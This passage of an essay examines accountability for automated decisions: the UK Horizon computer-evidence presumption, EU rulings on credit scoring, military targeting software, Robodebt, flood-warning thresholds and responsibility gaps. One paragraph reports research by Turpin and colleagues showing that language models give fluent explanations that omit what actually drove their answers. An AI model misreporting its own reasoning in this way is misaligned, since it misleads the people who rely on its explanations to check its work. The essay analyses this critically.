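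The presumption can also be wrong for most defendants even if it is right for nearly every computer. If 20 of 10,000 branches have a thief behind the counter, and the software shows a false shortfall in 0.5 per cent of the honest ones, there will be about 50 false shortfalls and 20 real ones. The software is right about 99.5 per cent of the branches, but about 71 per cent of the suspects are innocent.

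Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions by an Act in May 2024 (law firm Mayer Brown, 2025). By October 2025 the Ministry of Justice had assessed 1,002 cases and identified 611 people whose convictions the Act had quashed (Davies-Jones, 2026, *Letter from the Minister for Victims*).

The presumption is still in force, though the convictions no longer stand. In January 2025, the ministry asked for evidence on it and suggested keeping it for material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs, while treating software-generated evidence differently. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to restore the rule from before 1999. The law reform charity JUSTICE supported the amendment and had briefed Parliament in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). She withdrew it at the end of the debate and urged the government to return with a solution (Hansard, *Victims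 and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). A minister, Lord Stockwood, has hinted at a change in the law, speaking of bringing the issue to a "logical conclusion" (GRIP, *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*).

The government has a fair objection to expecting much from reform. It argues, according to the technology news site DIGIT, that the miscarriages of justice came from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and that no change to the presumption would stop someone from misleading a court. But a prosecutor who has to show that a system worked must at least ask for its fault records. If he then hides them, he is telling a more specific lie that others can expose.

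Newer software makes the presumption less useful even when everybody is honest. *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* points out that the justice system increasingly uses programs that output probabilities, for example to identify suspects, and calls both the old rule and the present one outdated. A face-recognition program can work as designed and still match the wrong person, so a jury that knows it was working properly does not know how often it makes that mistake.

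### When a score is the decision

European data protection law gives people some right to ask about automated decisions, but only if they can find out who decided. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The agency described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

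The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that producing such a score automatically is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when agreeing to, carrying out or ending a contract. According to the German court, a poor score led to refusal in almost every case.

The judges were worried that applicants would lack protection if only the lender made a decision. An applicant could then demand an explanation only from the lender, which does not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. SCHUFA knows, but would have no decision to explain. Most organisations that pass on conclusions in place of evidence have a similar gap. The ruling closes it by holding that the score itself can count as a decision, which SCHUFA must then explain. The court's test also resembles Luhmann's account of decisions, because whether the agency has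 decided anything depends on what the lender does next.

The ruling does not define "strongly". A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with poor scores clearly qualifies, but one that refuses 60 may have weighed other evidence, and national courts will have to judge such cases on their facts. The rule also applies only to automated processing of personal data with serious effects on the person concerned, so it would not help anyone question a human inspector's tick or software that scores bridges.

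A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with what the explanation must contain (case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court said she was entitled to learn, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

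Robodebt shows how useful that last kind of explanation can be. If the notices had said "if your employer had reported 13 fortnights of work instead of 26, you would have no debt", thousands of people would have known which fact to correct. But such an explanation does not let people check the rule itself. A customer who learns that another €200 of monthly income would have got her the phone still does not know whether people with her income usually fail to pay.

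The court ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. The basis of a decision can therefore be checked without becoming public, if the authority has the staff to examine it.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness or entitlement to public benefits. These systems must log events automatically, and the organisations using them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The people who oversee the systems must have the training and authority to interpret an output, disregard it or stop the system, and must stay alert to automation bias. People seriously affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the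 main elements of the decision.

Most of this does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to December 2027 for uses such as credit and benefits, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that are already regulated. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk classification, so people probably cannot make much use of it before then. Since August 2025, companies that release general-purpose AI models have had to document them and give information to firms that build on them, which helps those firms more than a refused borrower. For now, she has to rely mainly on data protection law as the two rulings interpret it.

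### Choosing targets in war

The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, but the laws of war impose their own duties. People who plan or order an attack must first do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. A building counts as one only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying or capturing it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. They must also take precautions to spare civilians, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.

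A system's output can inform some of these judgements without settling them. The International Committee of the Red Cross gives the example of software that reports 85 per cent confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank and recommends artillery. A commander can't tell from that figure who is in the house next to it. Even to judge whether the vehicle is an enemy tank, she needs to know whether the scores are well calibrated and whether anyone tested them in a similar town. The law also doesn't specify what percentage of confidence she needs.

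In its observations on the outside report *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the ICRC accepts that such software can help commanders consider more of the available information, as the law requires. But it insists that people must make the legal judgements, and thinks that relying on one system's output alone is unlikely to satisfy the law. It also warns that when a system merges several stages of analysis into one recommendation, the user may be left to judge only whether to trust the system.

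International courts generally assess such decisions by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, not by what turned out to be true. This protects a commander who relied on misleading evidence, but it also raises the question of what she should have known about her software. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) recommends that Danish commanders receive enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the standard.

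In November 2023, the Israeli military said on its website that Gospel, a system that recommends targets, uses automatic tools to produce targets quickly. According to the statement, Gospel extracts intelligence and gives a recommendation to an analyst, with the aim of matching the analyst's own identification. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, told the news site Ynet that a machine had produced 100 targets a day during the war of May 2021, whereas the military had once produced 50 a year in Gaza. Journalists have identified that machine as Gospel. In 2024, the military said that its information systems are only tools, and that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition.

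The other accounts are anonymous. In November 2023 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with current and former intelligence officers. One said the emphasis was on the quantity of targets, not their quality. According to the same report, a person looks at each target before an attack but need not spend long on it. The officers were in a position to know, and the journalists had reasons to protect them, but readers cannot tell how typical their experience was. Testimony about Lavender, a separate system that helps to identify suspected combatants, does not show how Gospel works.

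The two sets of statements are compatible, since an analyst can check every target but do it hastily. To judge how much the checks add, an outsider would need to know how long analysts spend on a recommendation, how many they reject, and how often the approved targets are wrong. The military has not published those figures. A survivor of a strike has no practical way to get them, whereas the German loan applicant could at least go to court.

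### People hide their reasons too

Officials and commanders also conceal their reasons, and sometimes do not know them. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenters sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they readily gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features found only on the face in their hand, such as earrings.

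It would therefore be unfair to demand a complete and truthful account of how software reached a decision when no official could give one for their own. Where the program is available, it has an advantage over the official. An investigator can run it again with one fact changed and see whether the answer changes, whereas nobody can rerun a minister's 2015 decision with different legal advice. An official questioned repeatedly could also become defensive or remember earlier answers, but the investigator can run the program a thousand times without either problem.

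But investigators can check people in other ways, by questioning them under oath and comparing their answers with what colleagues wrote at the time. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had so little direct evidence of what had happened that it relied heavily on emails, briefs and other documents, which showed that some explanations were untrue. Officials also differ from one another, so if one compliance officer habitually averages people's pay, a colleague may object. The officer's mistake also affects only her own files, whereas a rule in software affects every file it processes.

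Language models can explain an answer fluently, but the explanation may not describe what produced it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. This made the models more likely to choose A on the next question, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern and instead justified A on other grounds. The researchers could detect this because they were able to change the samples and compare the answers. An organisation that keeps only the model's explanation, without the exact input and the model version, cannot make this comparison.

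Records made at the time can show what a system received and displayed, which threshold it used, who approved the result, and how many seconds they took, but not what the approver was thinking. They also can't supply evidence that nobody collected, such as the condition of the joint under the river. If people know that others will read the records, some will write less in them or discuss awkward matters by telephone instead.

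An accurate record also does not reveal that a rule is bad. A perfect log of Robodebt would have shown the software correctly dividing $13,000 by 26 and correctly entering $500 for each fortnight. Someone had to compare the result with payslips to discover that it was wrong. The department introduced the online system in 2016 without properly evaluating its pilots. Checking a small random sample of debts by the old method would have been enough to reveal the problem. If 30 per cent of the debts in such a pilot had been wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 20 of them would have been 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand.

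## Whether a system can relieve the person who decides

A flood officer whose town buys a new warning system may hope for relief from workload, with fewer reports to read; from doubt about whether the river will rise; from the burden of choosing between evacuating people and leaving them at home; and from blame if the choice turns out badly. A system can provide one of these without the others. Robodebt spared compliance officers the work of checking files, but nobody learned anything more about what claimants had earned.

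### Less work and settled rules

Suppose the officer reads sixty gauge and rainfall reports an evening at two minutes each, which takes two hours. If software condenses them into a page she can read in five minutes, and she checks ten of the originals at random, she needs only 25 minutes. But if the town will hold her to account for anything in any of the sixty, she has good reason to read them all, and the saving disappears. The amount of work a system saves therefore depends partly on who answers for its mistakes.

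According to *Making Choices Rational*, an article on how Herbert Simon's ideas shaped organisation theory and AI, Simon thought that organisations could turn decision-making into explicit rules for people or machines to carry out. He divided a decision into three steps: listing the alternatives, working out their consequences, and comparing those consequences. He called a decision programmed if the organisation had a settled procedure for it, as a payroll office has for calculating wages. Unfamiliar problems were harder, but he expected computers to help break them down into smaller, well-defined ones.

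RAND's *What have computers to do with management?* (1959) predicted that as programmers solved the technical problems, the choice between a person and a computer would depend less on feasibility and more on economic and other consequences. This prediction has held up well. Software can now take the flood officer through all three of Simon's steps, and the open question is what the consequences of letting it do so would be.

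Evacuation can be a programmed decision if the town has agreed how bad each mistake would be. With the harms used earlier, the threshold is 10 per cent, and a simple program without any AI can compare the forecast with it. This relieves the officer of having to choose at midnight, because the council has already chosen, with time to argue about it.

The 10 per cent threshold works only on evenings like those the council had in mind. It comes from counting 2 for a false alarm and 18 for a miss. On an icy night, when buses may skid, evacuating might do twice as much harm. A false alarm would then count as 4, and a miss as 16 instead of 18, because evacuating in time would also have done 2 units more harm. The threshold becomes 4/(4 + 16), or 20 per cent, so at 15 per cent people should stay where they are. The program will send out the buses anyway unless its designers allowed for ice or the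 officer can overrule it.

A settled rule also offers some protection from blame. Lukas (2022) explains in *Programmiertes Entscheiden* that Luhmann took the idea of decision programmes from Simon but changed its meaning. Simon studied human behaviour and tried to reproduce people's rules of thumb in software, while Luhmann took legal decisions as his model. An official who correctly applies a legal rule can defend her decision even if the result is bad, and critics then have to complain to whoever made the rule.

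*Making Choices Rational* contrasts Simon's view with accounts in which calculation matters less. March, Simon's former co-author, observed that people often ask what someone in their position should do in a given situation, without comparing consequences. Luhmann suspected that organisations use efficiency to justify decisions after the event. Robert Burgelman found that strategy at the chip maker Intel had changed through internal rules and processes long before management formally decided to change it. If decisions often happen this way, a system that advises the person at the top may come too late to affect the choice, though it could still provide a respectable justification for it.

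### A better forecast and a shorter answer

Suppose that on evenings when the old forecast gave a 15 per cent chance of flooding, a better one gives either 3 per cent or 80. If both forecasts are well calibrated, about 15 of every 100 such evenings will bring a flood, so the better forecast must give 80 per cent on about 16 of the 100. The officer evacuates on those evenings and leaves people at home on the other 84.

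Another supplier offers a system that uses the old forecast but shows "no" instead of 15 per cent, because its engineers set the threshold at 50 per cent. The table compares these with two other arrangements on ordinary evenings, again counting 2 for each false alarm and 18 for each miss.

| What the officer receives | Who weighed the harms | Doubt about the river | Expected cost of mistakes over 100 evenings |
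|---|---|---|---|
| "15 per cent" | The officer | Unchanged | 170 |
| "Yes", from a 10 per cent threshold | The council, in advance | Unchanged | 170 |
| "No", from a 50 per cent threshold | The supplier's engineers | Unchanged | 270 |
| "3 per cent" or "80 per cent" | The officer | Smaller | About 52 |

The better forecast reduces uncertainty, whereas the system that answers "no" only absorbs it and moves the choice to engineers who may never have seen the town. The officer could easily feel just as relieved by either, and on most evenings she would leave people at home whichever she used.

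The better forecast may also expose her to more blame. When she evacuated on all 100 evenings, no flood caught anyone at home. With the new forecast, two or three floods will catch people at home, on evenings when the screen shows 3 per cent. False alarms fall from 85 to about three, so the town is much better off. But people are more likely to demand an inquiry into a flood that catches people at home than into 85 unnecessary evacuations.

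She also has to consider whether the system works. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) give a similar example in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*. A model that learned to spot flooded buildings from aerial pictures of Houston might not work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape is very different.

Suppose the screen shows 3 per cent, but the officer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the system doesn't work on her river. If it doesn't, she is back to 15 per cent, so her overall probability of a flood is

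0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 15% = 4.2%,

and she should still leave people at home. Evacuating would make sense only if she were more than 58 per cent sure that the system had failed. But if it tends to fail in violent storms, when the chance of a flood is 60 per cent, a suspicion of just over 12 per cent is enough. She therefore needs to know when the system fails as well as how often.

Like the investment firms that became less uncertain about markets and more uncertain about their models, she has exchanged doubt about the flood for doubt about the forecasts. This is usually a good exchange, because she can compare forecasts with what the river did over many evenings, but has only one chance to be right about tonight's flood.

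### What forecasts cannot settle

Some military planners hope that AI will eliminate uncertainty, not just reduce it. Probasco and colleagues quote a Russian statement that AI could change calculations about deterrence by "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment". They reply that some uncertainty is irreducible. Someone who tosses a fair coin thousands of times can become almost certain that the chance of heads is 50 per cent, but still cannot predict the next toss.

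They compare guessing an enemy's next move to playing rock, paper, scissors. Against an opponent who picks at random, any forecaster will be right one time in three, however good its model. People have measured the weather for a long time and understand its physical laws fairly well, but they can predict it reliably only about a week ahead. The weather also doesn't react to forecasts, whereas a commander who learns what the enemy's software expects can do something else.

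The argument rules out certainty, but not useful prediction. Real commanders have habits and supply problems, so their choices are not random. Probasco and colleagues accept forecasts based on well-understood physics, such as where a missile will land. They are more sceptical of forecasts of uprisings or of a campaign's outcome, and cite research showing that few battlefield models other than physics-based ones have been adequately validated.

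They also retell Herodotus's story of King Croesus, who asked the oracles whether to attack Persia. The oracles answered that he would destroy a great empire if he did. He went to war and destroyed his own. The prophecy was correct and it removed his doubt, but the oracles had not said which empire would fall.

*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) describes how reliance on language models for advice could become a feedback loop. Decision-makers facing an opaque problem have a strong reason to ask a model for help, but the opacity also makes the model's errors hard to detect. Because they see no errors, they trust the model more and supervise it less, and other organisations take their example as a recommendation.

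Experience would correct them slowly. An adviser who is right 60 per cent of the time has a 22 per cent chance of getting three decisions in a row right, and one who is right 90 per cent of the time has a 73 per cent chance. A government that makes three such decisions in twenty years can't confidently tell the two advisers apart, but a town that has made 300 routine decisions easily can if somebody recorded the outcomes.

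When Pilditch wrote, he saw no positive evidence that language models reasoned about such problems better than people, though he considered this quite achievable. Models have improved greatly since then, so his doubts about their ability now carry less weight. The feedback loop does not depend on those doubts, because a poor adviser can earn as much trust as a good one on questions whose answers nobody ever learns.

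### Prediction and judgement

The threshold formula divides the officer's task into estimating a probability from evidence about the river and weighing harms according to what the town cares about. In their 2018 book *Prediction Machines*, the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb proposed a similar division of labour, in which machines make predictions and people supply judgement, which here means working out how much each possible result matters.

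On this view, a system can relieve people of doubt, but they still have to choose, and they may have more choices to make. If a separate figure for each of forty streets replaces a single forecast for the whole town, the officer has to choose forty times an evening instead of once, and a street with a care home needs a different threshold from a street of warehouses.

The division is harder to maintain when the system recommends an action. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, contrasts predictions, which are inputs to a decision, with language model output, which proposes an action and gives reasons for it. When busy managers routinely receive such proposals, the advice becomes "delegated judgement". The manager still signs off on the decision, but the model has determined which options are presented and how the trade-offs are described.

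The company that sells the model also shapes its judgement by training it towards certain values. The customer can change the model's instructions but not its training. To find out how much this matters, Park gave four models 20 business dilemmas. In each, one option fitted values that vendors commonly train into their models, such as safety or honesty, and the other served a legitimate business aim. In one dilemma, tests on a food product show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. The company can keep producing and monitor the levels, or halt production until it finds the source.

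Each model answered every dilemma 50 times in neutral wording and 50 times under each type of pressure, which were shareholder interests, a financial crisis and competition. Park counted a reversal when a model switched from mostly favouring the value-based option to mostly favouring the other.

| Model | Dilemmas where it favoured the value-based option under neutral wording | Reversals under pressure |
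|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before the vendor's final training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after it | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

In a second test, the two versions of Llama ranked the interests of five groups in decisions such as where to cut costs. The earlier version put shareholders first in 69 per cent of its answers and customers first in 8 per cent. After the final training, shareholders came first in 28 per cent and customers in 42 per cent. Neither version was close to weighting the groups equally, so a company that used either one without testing it would have adopted priorities it didn't know about.

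Resisting pressure isn't always a fault, though Park treats the ability to reverse a recommendation as something organisations need. The pressure added no information about the contamination, and many managers would want an adviser who kept recommending caution when the only news was that shareholders were impatient. A more revealing test would vary the facts, for example by raising the contamination from 30 per cent of the legal limit to 95, to find when the advice changes. The two commercial models were also small ones from 2025, and choosing between two fixed options gave them little room to weigh anything.

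The results do support Park's point about who sets the terms. If engineers type a flood threshold into a program, the town can ask to see the number and have it changed. A language model may have no such number, because it learned its balance between safety and cost in training.

Some organisations might welcome this. Park suggests that they could use a model to break ties in disputes over safety and speed, or over the competing claims of different groups. Colleagues would avoid an argument because the model would rule some options out. Over time, the organisations might lose the ability to settle such disputes themselves and depend more on the vendor. Park raises this possibility for further research and has not tested it.

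A model can also do the arithmetic and leave the judgement to the people who should make it. If asked what the answer depends on, it could reply: "At a 15 per cent chance, evacuation is justified if a miss is more than about 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm." The officer thinks a miss is nine times as bad and the councillor thinks it is four times as bad, so they could then see exactly where they disagree.

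### Whether a model can choose

Grothe-Hammer argues in *Die De-Organisation von Organisation* that algorithms never choose. An algorithm in a given state either turns a given input into a fixed output or selects an output at random. Learning may change its state, so that the same input later produces a different output, but the new output is just as fixed. He thinks staff who work from a rulebook are different because they often break the rules, sometimes to the organisation's benefit.

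Other people nevertheless treat the output as a decision. Grothe-Hammer can accept this without claiming that anything happened in the machine's mind, because Luhmann defined decisions as communications. An output becomes a decision when somebody understands it as a choice that could have turned out differently, and people then look for someone to hold responsible.

Grothe-Hammer gives an example from 2015, during Barack Obama's presidency, when a racist search phrase led Google Maps users to the White House. Nobody at Google had chosen that result. People outside the company had in effect trained the software through what they entered. Google still apologised and switched off some of the map's functions. He concludes that organisations can play less and less of a part in the decisions they have to answer for, especially if they buy their algorithms from someone else and can only correct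 errors afterwards.

He was writing about systems such as search engines and programs that label pictures. Language models in 2026 can list several courses of action, argue against each, and recommend one. His technical premise still applies to them, because their output depends on the input, the settings and chance. But it proves less than it seems to, because a person in exactly the same state with the same evidence might not act differently either, and philosophers have long disputed whether choice requires that she could.

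When a newer model writes out the case for evacuating and then the case for staying, its recommendation depends partly on the text it has just produced. An older program that compares 15 with 10 does nothing similar. It seems reasonable to say that the newer model weighs alternatives, as long as nobody assumes that its written reasons fully explain its answer. Experiments with hidden patterns in sample questions have shown that they may not.

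Newer models also strengthen the social part of Grothe-Hammer's argument. A briefing that describes three options and rejects two of them looks much more like a decision than a score does. An officer who receives it may feel that somebody has already decided and she only has to agree.

Wendt (2021), in *Organized Futures. On the Ambiguity of the Digital Absorption of Uncertainty*, doubts that organisations should want so much relief. Wendt argues that they need some uncertainty that computers have not absorbed, because people can decide only where alternatives remain open, and new ideas come from unplanned alternatives. "When computing is done, no decision is made," Wendt writes. The flood case partly supports this, because only arithmetic remains once the council has set values for the harms and the forecaster has supplied a probability. But the council made a decision when it set those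 values.

Wendt also observes that software presents an organisation's options as tabs and buttons. If the officer's screen shows only "evacuate" and "stay", people may not think of moving just the care home, or of asking residents to sleep upstairs. To counter this, Wendt suggests having people meet and disagree, for example in exercises where they work through possible futures.

One of Wendt's reasons for this is that computation only recombines what already exists, so new solutions have to come from people talking to one another. That reason is now out of date, because language models can suggest courses of action that nobody in the room had considered. Park counts this among the reasons organisations want them. The worry about closed options is stronger when applied to many organisations at once. If forty towns consult the same model, they may all receive the same good idea and overlook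 the same danger. *Making Choices Rational* cites research warning that shared data and models could make organisations more alike, and Pilditch is also concerned about decisions becoming uniform.

### Who has to answer

According to a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, reproduced in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. Besio and colleagues agree that nobody can hold algorithms accountable for errors, but they argue that algorithms already absorb uncertainty for organisations and so take responsibility in Luhmann's sense.

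As a result, they argue, responsibility becomes scattered across people and technology, and colleagues dispute who should be accountable. They expect this to affect trust inside organisations and the capacity to innovate. For example, a flood officer who has to answer for a forecast she cannot check may start to distrust the department that chose the software, and she will probably not volunteer to test its replacement.

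Besio and colleagues first published their argument in June 2024. A language model can answer questions about its output, and even apologise, but whether this makes accountability possible depends on what accountability is for. In *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) list several reasons for wanting to know who is responsible for an error. People may want to punish someone, prevent the error from happening again, compensate the victims or explain to them what went wrong.

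A model can help explain a mistake, and its developers can retrain it to make the same mistake less likely. But it has no job or money to lose, so someone else has to pay any compensation and accept any penalty.

That person should be someone who could have acted differently. According to Bharosa and van den Hoven, people can properly be responsible only if they have moral agency, freedom, control and knowledge, and algorithmic decision-making can undermine these conditions. An officer who sees only "no" does not know that the forecast was 15 per cent. If the software also sends the evacuation orders and she cannot override it, she lacks both knowledge and control, even though her name is on the form.

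Managers can exploit this. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) use the term "agency laundering" for obscuring one's own moral responsibility by having a technology take an action, so that others do not demand an explanation when it goes badly. A mayor would be doing this if she approved the 50 per cent threshold and, after a flood, said only that the system gave no warning. She would have a better excuse if the supplier had concealed the threshold, although she could still have asked what it was.

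Sometimes nobody can separate the contributions of people and software. Beckers and Teubner, in *Human–algorithm hybrids as (quasi-)organizations*, argue that individual accountability then fails, and that people and algorithms should be viewed together as a collective actor. Google's apology for its map fits this idea fairly well. Collective accountability at least gives victims an organisation to approach. But it may not give any particular employee a reason to look at the threshold, so the town would still need to assign someone to do that.

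Heilbrunn (2026), in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, argues that people remain responsible under automation, but that it changes the conditions under which they can exercise that responsibility. He writes that organisations increasingly separate acting from understanding, and judging from deciding. In practice, the flood officer's ability to exercise responsibility depends on whether she can still find out what the number was and do something about it.

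### When nobody is to blame

Philosophers say there is a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm for which no person is fully responsible, although a person in its place would have been. The problem is older than AI. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* describes a ship that sinks, killing people, after taking an approved but riskier route. Its maintenance was routine but sloppy, its crew was trained, and faults in both ship and crew contributed. On traditional accounts, no individual or group is fully responsible for the amount of harm. *Responsibility gaps and technology* argues that the debate about machines repeats older disputes about responsibility, including how much weight to give reactions such as resentment and blame.

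Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are worth having, although most writers on the subject want to close them. In a tragic choice, every option violates some serious obligation, as when two patients need the only ventilator. People cope by persuading themselves that the choice was not tragic, by passing it to someone else, or by making it and living with the consequences. Passing the choice to another person only moves the burden. Danaher suggests that passing it to a machine is less burdensome, but people gain this benefit only if they accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible.

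A review in the online law journal Jotwell applies his paper's argument to content moderators, who look at disturbing material so that other users don't have to. If software did the job equally well, it would spare them psychological harm. The example is persuasive, but it doesn't require a responsibility gap, because the moderators suffer largely from what they have to watch, and the platform could remain fully responsible for what it removes.

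Mainz and colleagues make a broader argument that does not depend on tragic choices or on anyone feeling distress. They imagine a government choosing between human officials and an AI system to process applications for financial aid. Both would make the same number and kinds of errors, and every error would deprive someone of money they are owed. If officials make the errors, some of them also become responsible for wrongdoing. Mainz and colleagues think this is bad for the officials, who may face blame and guilt, and that it makes their lives worse even if nobody finds out. The government therefore has at least one reason to prefer the AI system, although other reasons may outweigh it.

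To support the more surprising part of this, they describe a parent whose daughter is in hospital after a fight. One person attacked and the other acted in self-defence, but nobody will ever know which was which. The parent still has reason to hope that her daughter was not the attacker, which suggests that being a wrongdoer is bad for a person apart from any punishment.

One objection is that automation also deprives officials of credit for right decisions. Mainz and colleagues respond with the example of a recruiter who can either judge two applications correctly, or judge three correctly and reject a fourth out of racial prejudice. If a right decision earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10, both options would total 20. Most people would prefer the first, which suggests that avoiding wrongdoing matters more than making more right decisions.

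That example depends largely on the recruiter's prejudice. An official who misreads an ambiguous payslip has made a mistake but may have done nothing wrong. Mainz and colleagues discuss officials who have limited or misleading information through no fault of their own, and suggest that they might suffer more than they deserve. But if those officials are not at fault, it is unclear that they are responsible for any wrongdoing. They need protection from unfair blame, which is easier to provide than a machine that nobody is accountable for.

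The assumption of equal accuracy also has to hold over time. Suppose each method handles 10,000 claims a year and wrongly refuses 2 per cent of them, or 200. If having to answer for errors leads the officials to find the causes and halve the rate, 100 fewer people a year go without money they are owed. That would be a lot to give up to spare officials the burden of responsibility. Mainz and colleagues can accept this, since they claim only that the gap has some value and that avoiding one may still be right in most real cases.

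It is also doubtful that real systems often leave nobody responsible. Some philosophers trace responsibility back to an earlier choice, as people do with a drunk driver who had lost control of the car by the time it crashed but had chosen to drink. On this view, whoever set the threshold at 50 per cent is responsible in the flood case. Responsibility is harder to trace when a language model's priorities emerged from training, but somebody still chose to use the model and could have tested it first, as Park did.

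The flood officer can be protected from unfair blame without leaving a gap in responsibility. If the council has published its threshold, and the forecaster's record shows that floods follow about 3 in 100 forecasts of 3 per cent, the officer can show that she was right to leave people at home on the evening the river rose. Residents whose houses flooded can then question the council about the threshold and the forecaster about the record.
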